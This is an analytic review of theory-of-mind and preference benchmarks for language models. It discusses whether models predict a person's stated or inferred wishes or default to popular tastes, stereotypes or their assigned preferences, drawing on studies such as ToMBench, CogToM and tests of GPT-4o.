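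| Question | Follow the person's wish | Go by what most people like | Go by what is good for the person | Go by the dish named last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which way does Ida want the lever to go? | Right | Left | Left | Left |
| Which way does Bo want it to go? | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| Can both get the dish they want? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spiteful version: which way does Bo want it to go? | Right | Left | Doesn't mind | Left |
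| Kind version: which way does Bo want it to go? | Left | Left | Doesn't mind | Left |

A model should get credit for the first story only if all three of its answers are right. Random guessing would then succeed one time in 18, and a model that assumed everyone wants pizza would never succeed. If each question were scored separately, that model would be right about Bo every time. The researcher should also vary the order of the sentences, the direction of the lever and which person has the unusual taste.

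The test needs some further controls:

- **Two machines.** Ida and Bo each have a machine of their own, so both can get what they want. A model that still says they can't is reacting to the difference in taste rather than to the single dish.
- **No wishes.** A note on the machine says that it must serve liver and onions, and the question is which way the lever should go. A model that gets this wrong has trouble with the lever.
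- **A false belief.** While Ida is out of the room, a technician rewires the machine so that left now serves liver and onions. She comes back knowing nothing about it, and the question is which way she will push the lever to get her liver. The answer is right, where she still believes it is. With this control, a researcher could check whether a model, like many three-year-olds, does better with competing desires than with false beliefs.

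The spiteful version also needs the open question "What does Bo want to happen to Ida?", asked in a separate run so that the options can't suggest an answer. A model might answer that he wants her to go hungry, suggest that he is only teasing, or refuse to answer. If it suggests teasing or refuses, but still chooses "right" for the lever, it has probably inferred what Bo wants but has trouble stating it.

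## Do models predict feelings from what a person wanted or from what usually pleases people?

In many desire-emotion tasks, a test-taker can predict the character's feelings from what most people like, without considering what the character wanted. Wellman and Woolley prevented this in their 1990 study of two-year-olds. In each story, a character looked for something he wanted, such as his rabbit. He found it in some stories, nothing in others, and an attractive substitute, such as a dog, in the rest.

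Most children would like a dog, so someone who predicts feelings from what usually pleases people should say the boy is happy, while someone who goes by his desire should say he is sad because he still has no rabbit. Both would expect him to be disappointed if he found nothing, so an empty hiding place can't show which method someone is using. The two-year-olds generally gave the same answers for the substitute as for the empty hiding place.

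Answers other than "sad" can also be sensible, because a real boy might forget the rabbit as soon as he saw the dog. A child could also get the answer right by checking whether the thing the boy found has the same name as the thing he wanted. This shortcut is less worrying than assuming that nice things make everyone happy, because a mismatch between what someone wanted and what they found is close to what it means for a desire to go unfulfilled.

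Yuill's 1984 stories test the opposite combination, an outcome that most people would dislike but the character wanted. In these stories, the character wants to do harm and succeeds. The table shows how the character should feel if his feelings depend only on his desire.

| | He wanted this outcome | He wanted something else |
|---|---|---|
| Most people would like it | Happy | Sad (finds a dog, wanted a rabbit) |
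| Most people would dislike it | Happy (Yuill's wrongdoer) | Sad |

Predictions based on what usually pleases people are right in the top left and bottom right cells and wrong in the other two.

Unexpected feelings can also have causes other than desires. Surprise, for example, depends on beliefs. In 1991, Julie Hadwin and Josef Perner found that children could judge pleasure at about three, but most couldn't judge surprise until five or later. A test that mixes feelings with different causes can therefore misrepresent how well anyone understands desires.

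### A bicycle instead of a computer

ToMBench's Unexpected Outcome Test has 100 stories with three questions each. One story closely resembles the one about the rabbit. Xiao Ming gets a bicycle for his birthday, and the first question is whether he feels embarrassed, happy, disappointed or regretful. The second question is why he is disappointed when he should be happy, and one option is that he was hoping for a computer. The last question is again how he feels, but it now includes the fact that he hoped for a computer or a new game.

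The first question tests what Chen and colleagues call typical emotional reactions. It shows which emotion a model predicts without any information about the person. It isn't strictly a congruent item, because it doesn't mention what Xiao Ming wanted. A congruent item would describe a boy who hopes for a bicycle and gets one. The last question tests atypical reactions, and a model that still answered "happy" would get it wrong.

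The table gives the percentage of correct answers on both kinds of question. It also includes ToMBench's 40 questions on discrepant emotions, in which people feel differently about the same event. The models received the plain prompt, and the scores for the last four come from Thiyagarajan and colleagues.

| Who answered | Typical | Atypical | Discrepant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students, in Chinese | 93 | 94 | 92.5 |
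| GPT-4, November 2023, in Chinese | 97 | 64 | 90 |
| GPT-4, November 2023, in English | 94 | 55 | 92.5 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023, in English | 86 | 56 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 47 | 75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 92 | 55 | 72.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75 | 47 | 80 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68 | 39 | 60 |

The students did equally well on typical and atypical reactions, but GPT-4o scored 44 points lower on the atypical ones. We would expect such a gap if models relied on what usually pleases people. However, a model that always did so would score close to zero on questions like the one about the bicycle. A model that ruled out the usual feeling and guessed among the other three options would score about 33 per cent. Most of the models did better than that, so they must have considered the person's circumstances to some extent.

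Some of the wrong answers may also have little to do with desire. A model that said Xiao Ming was regretful rather than disappointed would get no credit, although both words fit someone who didn't get what he wanted. All ten models that Chen and colleagues tested did better on the atypical questions in Chinese than in English, averaging 52 per cent and 45 per cent respectively, so translation may have blurred such distinctions. Even in Chinese, the highest score was 65 per cent, from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with step-by-step prompting.

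Oddly, GPT-4o did no better than GPT-3.5. Some feature of the questions may cause errors in models of very different ability, though the students had no trouble with the questions.

Models came closer to the students when the question gave the feeling and asked for the reason. Judging by their scores on the whole test, the students got about 81 per cent of these questions right, compared with about 65 per cent for the November version of GPT-4 in English and 67 per cent for GPT-4o. ToMBench classes these questions as "sequence false beliefs", so a model gets a point for understanding beliefs when it correctly answers that Xiao Ming wanted a computer. None of the test's 300 questions counts towards ToMBench's desire score.

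With SimToM, the prompt that asks a model to take the character's perspective, GPT-4o's score on atypical reactions rose from 47 to 55 per cent. The other four models did worse with it.

The November version of GPT-4 matched the students on discrepant emotions, but these questions may not require it to recognize an unusual taste. If two people compete for a prize, the winner will probably be happy and the loser disappointed, as most people would be in their places. A model can predict both feelings from what is good for each person, without identifying any unusual wishes. A model that predicted the same feeling for everyone would get about half of such questions right.

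### Where unusual feelings come from

Only some of the unusual feelings in these benchmarks come from desires. The table gives four examples from ToMBench and CogToM.

| Story | Feeling | Explanation | Source of the feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao Ming gets a bicycle | Disappointed | He hoped for a computer | A desire |
| Li Xiao's friend wins an award for best paper | Happy and sad | She didn't win an individual award herself | A desire, which the story leaves unstated |
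| Mike wins a piano competition | Guilty | Perhaps he is hiding a mistake, or his brother works too hard to pay for his lessons | A moral judgement |
| Xiaomei wins a singing competition | Uncomfortable | She worries that a friend will be jealous or disappointed | A belief about somebody else |

CogToM has 119 questions on atypical emotions. In the example, Xiaomei lowers her head and grips the hem of her clothes while everyone applauds, and the model has to say why. Only one option involves an unsatisfied wish: she doesn't think the prize is good enough. Tong and colleagues mark it wrong because her posture suggests tension, though a disappointed winner might hang her head too. The students who checked these questions agreed on 95 per cent of the answers, compared with 99 per cent for the 118 questions on typical emotions.

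In both sets of questions, the model must identify the cause of a feeling that the story has already described. In the example of a typical emotion, a boy sees a little dog and jumps about with smiling eyes. Three of the four explanations are unpleasant, such as feeling unwell, so a model can choose the remaining one without any other information about him.

CogToM has separate tasks for emotions caused by beliefs, memories and moral judgements, which makes its results easier to interpret than ToMBench's. But it has no separate task for unusual emotions caused by desires. The closest questions are about how twins feel when only one gets the restaurant she wanted, and CogToM counts those under desire.

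CogToM's affective perspective-taking task has 230 questions and covers discrepant emotions. In one story, a boy who loves extreme sports screams on a roller coaster while the girl beside him shuts her eyes tightly. The official answers are "excited" for him and "afraid" for her. The story mentions his taste but not hers, so a model has to infer her fear from her behaviour. In the published English version, both questions ask how the boy feels, although the second answer is about the girl. If the version used to test models has the same error, no model could reliably get both right.

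Other stories given to GPT-5.1 as examples for this task depend on obligations or embarrassment. In one, Xiaoli's boyfriend invites her best friend to a romantic film, and the official answer is that Xiaoli feels angry. "Sad", another option, seems just as reasonable. The students agreed on only 80 per cent of the answers in this task, the lowest of CogToM's nine emotion tasks.

Tong and colleagues describe models' results on both emotion and desire as near the ceiling. The answers that GPT-5.1 drafted while writing the questions are also indirect evidence that it rarely misjudges feelings. Where both students agreed, its drafts matched their answers on every atypical question, about 99 per cent of questions in the affective perspective-taking task, and about 92 per cent of questions about feelings that depend on beliefs.

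Neither benchmark's emotion questions clearly test whether a model understands that somebody can enjoy doing harm. The moral-emotion questions come closest, but Chen and colleagues say these test whether a model understands that bad feelings may follow a bad action. A model could do well by assuming that wrongdoers always feel bad, the mistake Yuill found in children under four. The November version of GPT-4 scored 90 per cent on ToMBench's 40 moral-emotion questions in English, the same score the students got in Chinese, but this doesn't show how it would describe a bully who was pleased to have hurt someone.

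*EmoBench* (2024) tests emotional intelligence with 400 questions in English and Chinese, according to the survey *Affective Computing in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024). Some questions test whether a model understands feelings. Others test whether it can apply that understanding to a dilemma, such as what to do when a relative asks for money and you have financial problems yourself. According to Tong and colleagues, EmoBench covers all nine emotion abilities on their list but none of the four desire abilities. An overall EmoBench score is therefore poor evidence of whether a model connects feelings with wishes.

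### Amy's two colleges

Another way to test whether a model uses a person's desire is to keep the outcome the same and change only what the person wanted. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) does this with short stories. In one, Amy is applying to college. In half of the versions she wants to go to the local state college rather than a private liberal arts college, and in the other half she wants the reverse. One college accepts her and the other rejects her. The versions also differ in whether she thinks she can influence the decision, which may affect whether she feels, for example, joyful or grateful.

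These choices produce eight versions of Amy's story. For each version, a model answers four questions: how she feels, which college she wanted, which one accepted her, and whether she felt in control. Each question supplies the other three pieces of information. In *What's Next in Affective Modeling?*, Yongsatianchot, Theill-Madsen and Marsella (2023) had similarly asked GPT-4 to predict a person's goal, belief or emotion from the other two.

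Gandhi and colleagues wrote 1,280 questions from 20 background stories, but only ten vary what the person wants. The others vary whether the outcome is safe and whether the person expected it. Half of the questions also include a picture of the person's face. The ten stories about wants provide 80 text-only questions about how people feel when they do or don't get what they wanted, and another 80 about what they must have wanted.

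The researchers collected answers from 567 people, about 20 for each question, and treated the most common answer as correct. They had also assigned answers in advance from psychological theory, but these often differed from what people said. For emotion inferences in the stories about safety and expectation, participants gave the majority answer 69 per cent of the time, while the theory's answers matched it only 41 per cent of the time. Scoring by theory would therefore have marked the most common answer wrong more often than right.

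When asked how people like Amy feel, participants agreed with the majority 64 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62 per cent. There were four options, two pleasant and two unpleasant. If the majority answer changed with the college Amy had hoped for, a model that ignored her wishes could be right at most half the time, because it would give the same answer in both cases. Claude scored 12 points above that limit, slightly more than the margin of error, which is about ten points for 80 questions. Claude may have been better at telling whether Amy was pleased than its score suggests, since it could lose marks for confusing joy with gratitude.

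The questions about what Amy wanted give a clearer result because they had only two options, so a model that ignored her feelings would be right half the time. GPT-4 Turbo scored 71 per cent when it answered directly and 89 when it reasoned step by step, while Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 74 to 80. Participants agreed with the majority 86 per cent of the time. Gandhi and colleagues report that Claude rose from 69 to 88 per cent, but they give a confidence interval of 75 to 80 for the second figure, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

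GPT-4 Turbo's 89 per cent doesn't mean that it understood Amy better than people did, because the human figure measures how often one person agreed with most of the others. A model that always gave the most common answer would score 100 per cent, even if it understood her no better than the average participant.

Step-by-step reasoning may have helped here because the questions take several steps to answer. For example, if the state college accepted Amy and she is disappointed, she must have wanted the other college. On ToMBench's questions about atypical reactions, which state the wish, the November version of GPT-4 scored 55 per cent in English with or without step-by-step reasoning.

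Models could also use Amy's wish and her feelings to work out which college had accepted her. Participants agreed with the majority on 92 per cent of such questions, compared with 87 per cent for Claude and 81 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude's score fell to 73 per cent when the question also included a picture of her face, even though the text already stated how she felt. Claude probably had trouble interpreting the computer-generated faces rather than understanding what Amy wanted.

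Amy's story gives a model little reason to ignore her wishes, because plenty of people would be glad to get into either college. Most children would love a bicycle as a present, so a model has to override a stronger expectation to predict Xiao Ming's disappointment. The two sets of results would fit a model that gives some weight to a person's wishes, but not enough to outweigh a strong general preference. They would also fit a model that infers both people's feelings equally well but sometimes chooses "regretful" instead of "disappointed".

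## When models answer wrongly, are they choosing what most people would like?

A model that gives Ayaka the wrong food may be using a generic default, choosing what most people would want instead of what she wants. But it may also be choosing the favourite food the prompt assigned to it, repeating a food it has just read about, or failing to answer in the required form. All these errors lower the score in the same way.

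The lowest scores on CogToM's Yummy-yucky Task were 5 per cent for Qwen-7B-Chat and under 20 per cent for Llama-2-7B. Both are below chance, so they are good cases to check for a pattern in the wrong answers. On 112 questions, random guessing would produce a score as low as Qwen's less than once in ten million attempts.

### Cookies, carrot or orange?

Some models choose an option because of its letter. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a study of whether models can predict people's views on policy proposals, models without extra training for the task always chose option A at a temperature of zero. But always choosing A couldn't produce Qwen's score. Tong and colleagues rotated the options in four of the five trials per question, so each letter was correct in exactly one of the four. A model that always chose A would get at least one answer in five right, and about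 25 per cent on average.

Replies in the wrong form could lower a score further. The model was told to answer with a letter in double square brackets and no explanation. Qwen scored 71 per cent on hidden emotions under the same instructions, so it could usually follow them. In the Yummy-yucky question, the model is also told that it loves cookies, and a chatbot might reply that it doesn't eat. But unusable replies would explain Qwen's score of 5 per cent only if it gave them most of the time, which seems unlikely.

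These faults could explain Llama-2-7B's whole score. If it always chose A but only three-quarters of its replies were readable, it would score about 19 per cent. Its result is therefore weak evidence that its answers favoured any particular food.

Qwen seems to have favoured one or more of the wrong foods. In the published example, the wrong foods are cookies, carrot and orange, and there is no "cannot tell" option. Tong and colleagues report how often models were right, but not which wrong foods they chose. Cookies seem the most likely choice, but a model could choose them by following any of several rules. The right-hand column of the table shows an invented variation in which most of these rules lead to different foods. In it, Ayaka tries a carrot, broccoli, a cookie and finally an orange, and likes only the broccoli, while "you" enjoy carrots and dislike the rest.

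| Rule | Published question | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Follow Ayaka's taste | Broccoli | Broccoli |
| Choose what most people like | Cookies | Cookies |
| Choose what "you" like | Cookies | Carrot |
| Choose the food beside "enjoy" | Cookies | Carrot |
| Choose the food she tasted last | Cookies | Orange |
| Choose a food nobody has criticized | Orange | None fits |

A model that picked the last food named before the options would answer "carrot" to the published question, because the sentence about "your" tastes ends with "carrots".

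Even without a count of the wrong answers, Qwen's score fits a rule of choosing "your" favourite better than a rule of choosing the most popular food. The two people's tastes always differ in this task, so a model that always chose "your" favourite would score zero. A model that always chose the most popular food would be right whenever the other person liked that food. If that happened in 20 of the 112 questions, the model would score about 18 per cent. For it to score only 5 per cent, that could happen in no more than about six questions, and it would probably happen in more if the foods varied much. But if "you" nearly always like sweets and the other person nearly always likes vegetables, the two rules would score about the same.

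Tong and colleagues have released their code and data, and anyone can download Qwen-7B-Chat, so a researcher could rerun the task and count how often the model chooses each food.

Qwen is unlikely to have failed because the story required it to reason about beliefs. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) describes a small programming language for modelling how children think about other people. The language can reproduce the toddlers' choice of broccoli with its statement for what someone wants, without its statement for what someone thinks.

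### Chocolate, vegetables and sensible people

An answer based on word association can look very much like a choice of what most people would like. Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the paper on the mislabelled popcorn bag, also includes a question partly about desire. The model has to complete a passage that says Sam, who found the bag, is delighted and "loves eating".

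When the bag is closed, "chocolate" is the right answer. It is also a common way to finish that sentence, and presumably more people love chocolate than popcorn. A model that still answers "chocolate" when the bag is transparent may be copying the label, completing a familiar phrase or choosing what most people like.

Swapping the two foods would help distinguish these explanations. If chocolate were in a transparent bag labelled "popcorn", a model that copied the label would be wrong, while one that followed popular taste would be right. Separating popular taste from familiar phrasing is harder, because people write more often about foods that many people love.

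A model's training may also make it favour healthy or sensible choices. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025), models expressed far more concern than people do about moral and health risks, but were often less cautious when asked about taking risks themselves. These answers are about the models' own attitudes, so they don't show what a model would expect Ayaka to eat. A preference for healthy food would also have helped Qwen with the published question, because the right answer is broccoli, but it would make a wrong answer more likely if Ayaka wanted the cookies. A question could rule out both health and popularity as explanations for a correct answer by having Ayaka want something that is neither healthy nor popular, such as a bowl of cold lard.

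Models may also predict that people will choose more rationally than people actually do. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) cites earlier research in which models treated people as highly rational decision-makers. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, consistently chose the option with the highest expected gain unless told to do otherwise.

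The option with the highest average payoff isn't always the one most people would choose. Many people would take a certain £45 over a coin toss for £100, although the toss is worth £50 on average. A model that chose by average payoff and expected others to do the same would predict that they would toss the coin. That prediction would also be a generic default, but based on an ideal chooser rather than a typical one.

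The evidence that models act like ideal choosers is mixed. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that simulated participants in business experiments seem more rational on average than real ones. One experiment measured how strongly a forecaster reacts to the latest change, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it. When changes were mostly temporary, the ideal was 0, people scored 0.59, and four models scored between 0.15 and 0.40. When changes tended to last, the ideal was 0.94, people scored 0.89, and the models scored between 0.26 and 0.71. The models seem to have reacted weakly in both settings, which happened to put them closer to the ideal than people in the first but further from it in the second.

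Models may also infer what is good from other people's choices in the prompt. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tests this by showing models people's preferences between currencies, which don't match what the currencies are worth. It argues that models copy human choices even when the choices say nothing about the relevant preferences. A question that mentions what "everyone else" is having could therefore create a bias towards the popular option.

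### The liberal who wants more military spending

A researcher can test whether a default can override an explicit instruction by asking a model to speak for someone with an unusual combination of views. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, used American survey data to find opinions that are more common in one group than in another. They told models to write statements that a given person would agree with, such as a political liberal who supports more military spending. In other cases the opinion was typical of the group, or they named no group.

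Seven models each produced 50 statements for each persona. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the assigned opinion or the opposite one. On a sample of 1,200 statements, its judgements agreed closely with those of human raters. The table gives the average percentage of statements that supported the assigned opinion.

| Subject | No group named | Opinion typical of the group | Opinion untypical of the group |
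|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

Naming a group that fits the opinion made almost no difference. Naming one that doesn't fit lowered the political score by about 16 points, so the models responded to the stereotype. Still, about three-quarters of their statements supported the opinion they had been given. On the log-odds scale used earlier for the broccoli study, the assigned opinion had an effect of about 1.8 in politics, compared with about 0.7 for the stereotype.

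The models don't seem to have relied on their own opinions. Liu and colleagues also asked each model the original survey questions and recorded which side it favoured. The models were better at arguing for that side only 51.5 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

Some of the apparent errors may come from the scoring. Someone writing as this liberal might reasonably begin, "I usually want the army to have less money, but not this year." The judge had to choose one side, and GPT-4 and the human raters disagreed on some statements that mentioned both opinions. Atypical personas probably produce more such statements, which would exaggerate the gap.

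The political gap was smaller in larger models of Tulu 2, a set of models built on Llama 2. In the version trained only to imitate example answers, the gap was 26 points with 7 billion parameters and 11 with 70 billion. In the version also trained on people's preferences between answers, it shrank from 24 points to 9. But it was about 15 points in both sizes of Llama 2's own chat model. GPT-3.5 Turbo supported typical political opinions every time and untypical ones 83.5 per cent of the time, but showed no such drop on gender. All seven models date from 2023, so the gaps may differ in newer ones.

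Relying on a stereotype is also different from choosing what most people would like. A model that gave everyone the opinion most Americans hold would give liberals and conservatives the same opinion. Liu and colleagues' models made the opposite mistake by treating a liberal as if she agreed with other liberals about everything. But in the survey, 44.5 per cent of people who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

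### Forty students who all agree

Another way to study these errors is to tell a model what it has chosen and ask how many other people would choose the same. People tend to overestimate how many others would make the same choice as them, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B with four stories from a 1977 psychology study. In one, a student has to vote on whether the class will write papers individually or in groups.

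The researchers invented 40 students, who differed in name, gender and nationality, and had each model play all of them. They first let the models choose for themselves. Every student played by GPT-4, Claude and Llama voted for individual papers, as did 37 of the 40 played by Mixtral.

This looks like a generic default, but another story suggests otherwise. When students had to choose whether to sign, all of GPT-4's and Llama's signed, while all of Claude's and Mixtral's refused. A majority can't both sign and refuse, so at least two of the models had a default that wasn't the popular choice. A student's name and nationality are also poor reasons to sign or refuse, so the models weren't ignoring anything important about the students.

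Because the free choices were so one-sided, Choi and colleagues assigned each student an option and asked what percentage of the public would agree. They compared the estimated support for the same option between students who had been assigned it and students who hadn't. In the story about papers, Claude's two averages were 60 and 40 per cent, while GPT-4's were 60.0 and 59.7. Each model showed the effect in three of the four stories. The effect was generally weaker than in people, but Choi and colleagues couldn't test the difference statistically because they didn't have the original human answers.

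A gap between the two estimates can be rational. Suppose someone has no idea how popular group work is and learns that one student chose it. Under a standard rule for estimating proportions, she should expect about two-thirds of students to choose it, or one-third if that student had chosen individual papers. This 33-point gap is larger than Claude's. People usually know more about other students, so their gap should be smaller. And an option that the researchers assigned is no evidence of what anyone else would choose.

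Qwen's error seems closer to the false consensus effect than to a belief about what most people like. In both cases, telling a model what "you" prefer changes its answer about somebody else. But Choi and colleagues ask about the public, whose views the story doesn't give, whereas CogToM states Ayaka's taste clearly. A model could therefore overestimate how many people share its assigned opinion and still correctly choose broccoli for Ayaka.

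### When the average is the best guess

Predicting what most people like is often sensible when nothing else is known about a person. Suppose 70 per cent of drivers prefer a car with a longer range to a cheaper one. A model that predicts the longer range for every driver will be right about 70 per cent of them. If it instead predicts the longer range for a random 70 per cent of drivers, its predictions will match the group's overall split but be right for only about 58 per cent of individuals.

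In *Using LLMs to Model the Beliefs and Preferences of Targeted Populations*, Namikoshi, Filipowicz and colleagues (2024) trained models to match people's answers to a survey about electric cars. They studied how temperature affects the trade-off between matching the group and matching individuals. A model that always gives the majority's answer may be maximizing its chance of being right. This is a mistake only if the model has been told something about the person that should change the prediction.

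Predicting a group's preferences well isn't evidence that a model can predict each individual's. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* trained a model on a sample of participants and used it to predict others' choices from details such as their demographic characteristics. Adding these predictions to the sample could reproduce the whole group's preferences better than the sample alone. But if the model wrongly predicted that one participant would support a proposal and another would oppose it, the errors would cancel out in the total.

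Average preferences can be a poor guide to what a particular person likes. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) looked at 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. It ranked the chatbots separately for each user and measured how well each ranking matched the overall one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For 66 users, or 57 per cent, the figure was below 0.1. Some of that mismatch may be noise, because a ranking based on one person's votes is much less reliable than one based on everybody's. The study doesn't test whether a model could predict the differences between people.

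In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn from one person's choices. They simulated decision-makers with known attitudes to risk, showed models some of each decision-maker's choices between gambles, and asked for recommendations in new cases. The recommendations became more accurate as the models saw more choices. A model that relied entirely on what people usually prefer wouldn't improve this way.

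The improvement was uneven. GPT learned risk aversion better than disappointment aversion, a particular dislike of outcomes that fall short of expectations. Gemini did best when disappointment aversion was high, while Claude learned effectively across the widest range of attitudes. This may be because each model starts with its own idea of a typical decision-maker and learns more easily about people who fit that idea. Kim and colleagues compared the recommendations with each simulated person's best choice rather than with the average person's, so we can't confirm this from their accuracy scores.

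### Which models have a generic default?

None of these experiments clearly shows a model ignoring the information it was given about a person and choosing what most people like. Qwen-7B-Chat comes closest, but it was probably following the taste the prompt assigned to it.

The evidence is better for a weaker default, which causes wrong answers only some of the time. All seven models that Liu and colleagues tested were less accurate when a person's political opinion was unusual for their group, though the default there was a stereotype rather than popular taste. Among somewhat newer models, the most suggestive result is GPT-4o's low score on unusual feelings in ToMBench, though this may be partly because it confused similar emotions.

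The evidence suggests that the strongest models of late 2025 do not default to what most people would like, at least when the story states the preference. GPT-5.1's draft answers about who wanted which food always matched the students'. This default would be easier to detect in such a model if the story only hinted at an unusual wish, for instance if Ayaka said nothing about the food but finished her broccoli and left the cookie.

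## What does a correct answer show about a model's grasp of human preferences?

Suppose a model reads that Ayaka finished her broccoli and left the cookie, and it answers that she prefers broccoli. It has done more than a model that reads "Ayaka likes broccoli" and repeats it. But it might still predict that she will choose cookies next week, or buy her cookies when asked to get her lunch. Inferring a preference from behavior, using it to predict a later choice, and acting on it are different abilities, and a model can have one without the others.

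| Ability | A test with Ayaka | How a model could pass without it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a stated preference | The story says that she likes broccoli. What does she like? | Copy the word after "likes" |
| Inferring a preference from behaviour | She finishes the broccoli and leaves the cookie. What does she like? | Name the food beside "finishes" |
| Using a preference consistently in new predictions | The café next door has only cookies. Will she walk to the one that serves broccoli soup? | Learn a separate habit for each type of question |
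| Acting on a preference | Order her lunch. | Order a popular dish that happens to suit her |

The published ToMBench and CogToM questions about differing tastes mainly test whether a language model can repeat a stated preference. A preference model is whatever in a system lets it predict what a given person would choose across situations, which takes more than repeating a stated preference.

### Three balls out of six

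In 2023, Ma and colleagues made an early attempt to test inference by asking a model to judge a character's preferences from its moves on a grid. The grid held two kinds of object, such as three blue balls and three white ones, and the character had to pick up three objects quickly. The researchers trained the characters by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In half of the episodes, one colour was worth ten times as much to the character as the other, and in the rest both were worth the same. The model could answer "white ball", "blue ball" or "no preference".

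The third option is a good idea because a question that offers only two colours reveals that the character prefers one of them. With the third option, a model that always attributes a preference to the character can't get more than half of the answers right.

A model could still do very well just by counting. Suppose that characters with a preference always collect three balls of their favourite colour, and that the colours are scattered at random. An indifferent character would collect three of the same colour one time in ten. So a model that named a colour whenever all three balls matched, and otherwise answered "no preference", would be right 95 per cent of the time.

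Counting the balls a character picks up doesn't account for how far it had to go to get them. A character that walks past three white balls to reach the blue ones shows a much clearer preference than one that picks up three blue balls beside it. A stricter test would include both cases and measure the model's confidence in its answers.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were too weak at inferring preferences for this to matter, though Ma and colleagues tested them on only 100 episodes and both models are now old. The questions about Amy's college applications, published a year later, also required models to infer what she wanted, but from her feelings rather than her actions.

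### Fruit, films and fifty steps

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on two tasks with the same logical structure. They made effort a factor in the problem and also checked whether the model uses what it infers.

In one task, Jason stands beside a closed box. A covered basket is in the opposite corner of the room, about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has beliefs about the contents, and he likes either both fruits or only one. The model has to predict which container he will open. If he weighs fruit against effort, he will cross the room only when he thinks the basket holds a fruit he likes and the box doesn't.

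The other task is set at a foreign film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and both last two hours. Each is an action film, a romance or a mixture, and the character again has beliefs about which is which. The early film corresponds to the box, the late one to the basket, and the genres to the fruits, so every question about fruit has a matching question about films.

Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of a simple program that combines beliefs, tastes and effort, and with versions of it that leave something out. GPT-4o agreed best with the full program on both tasks. The full program chooses the box 85 per cent of the time, which makes this agreement less impressive. But GPT-4o agreed less well with a rule that always chooses the box, so it must sometimes have correctly predicted that Jason would cross the room.

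The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o's answers about fruit predicted its answers to the matching questions about films. They also reversed the task, giving the model an action and asking what the character believed or liked. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model's answers on one task perfectly predicted its answers on the other.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the tasks | 95% confidence interval |
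|---|---|---|
| What the character will do | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| What he believes | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| What he likes | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| What he believes and likes | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

The figure for desires is strikingly low, but many of the questions give a model very little evidence of what Jason likes. He can hold nine combinations of beliefs about the two containers and take either of two actions, which makes 18 cases. Under the program's rules, the action reveals exactly what he likes in only four of them, such as when he leaves a box that he thinks holds apples for a basket that he thinks holds oranges. In another four, it rules out one of his three possible tastes. In five more, he opens the box, as he would whatever his taste. In the last five, he crosses the room though no taste gives him a reason to, for example from a box that he thinks holds both fruits to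 a basket that he thinks holds both.

In those last ten cases, a model can rely only on general assumptions about what people like, which may differ between oranges and romantic films. GPT-4o's results on the four cases with a definite answer would be more informative.

The high figure for beliefs is also ambiguous. The question included the real contents of the containers, so a model that assumed Jason was always right would give matching answers on both tasks without understanding much about belief. The correlation for actions may also make the two sets of predictions look more different than they were. If each prediction were a choice of one option, and 85 per cent were for the nearer one, the two sets could agree 87 per cent of the time and still have a correlation of about 0.48. This is only a rough comparison, because GPT-4o's answers were probabilities.

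In one part of the study, the researchers check whether the desires GPT-4o infers would produce the actions they are supposed to explain. Suppose GPT-4o reads that Jason crossed the room and infers that he likes only oranges. The researchers can add that taste to the original question, keep his beliefs the same, and see where GPT-4o now expects him to go. If it expects him to open the box instead, the inferred taste doesn't explain why he crossed the room. A model can pass this check without inferring the same taste a person would. For example, a model that assumed people seek out food they dislike would pass if it also used that assumption to predict their actions.

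The researchers also tried a stricter check, using Bayes' rule to calculate what GPT-4o should infer if its own predictions about actions were right. They report that it fell short on both checks in both tasks and conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated, which seems too strong. If they included the five cases in which Jason crosses the room for no reason, even their own program would pass only 13 of the 18 desire cases (72 per cent), because no taste explains those five.

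GPT-4o's agreement with the full program dropped noticeably when the task used films instead of fruit, and the next best match was a program that ignores beliefs. Switching to films is no reason to stop considering what the character thinks is showing, even though a person might well mind an 85-minute wait more than a short walk and so choose the early film more often. The study is reasonable evidence that this version of GPT-4o lacked a single preference model that worked equally well for fruit and films. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to have the same problem, but they tested only one.

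### The persuader who doesn't ask

A system that acts for someone often has to find out what they want first. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game called MindGames, in which the player has to persuade a partner to choose one of three policy proposals. The proposals might affect, for example, how fast companies develop AI, how safe it is and how much the public trusts it. The player is told all the effects, and the partner is given only some of them. The partner is a simple bot that picks whichever proposal best fits its assigned values and the facts it has. It answers questions about those values and facts, but gives no information unless asked.

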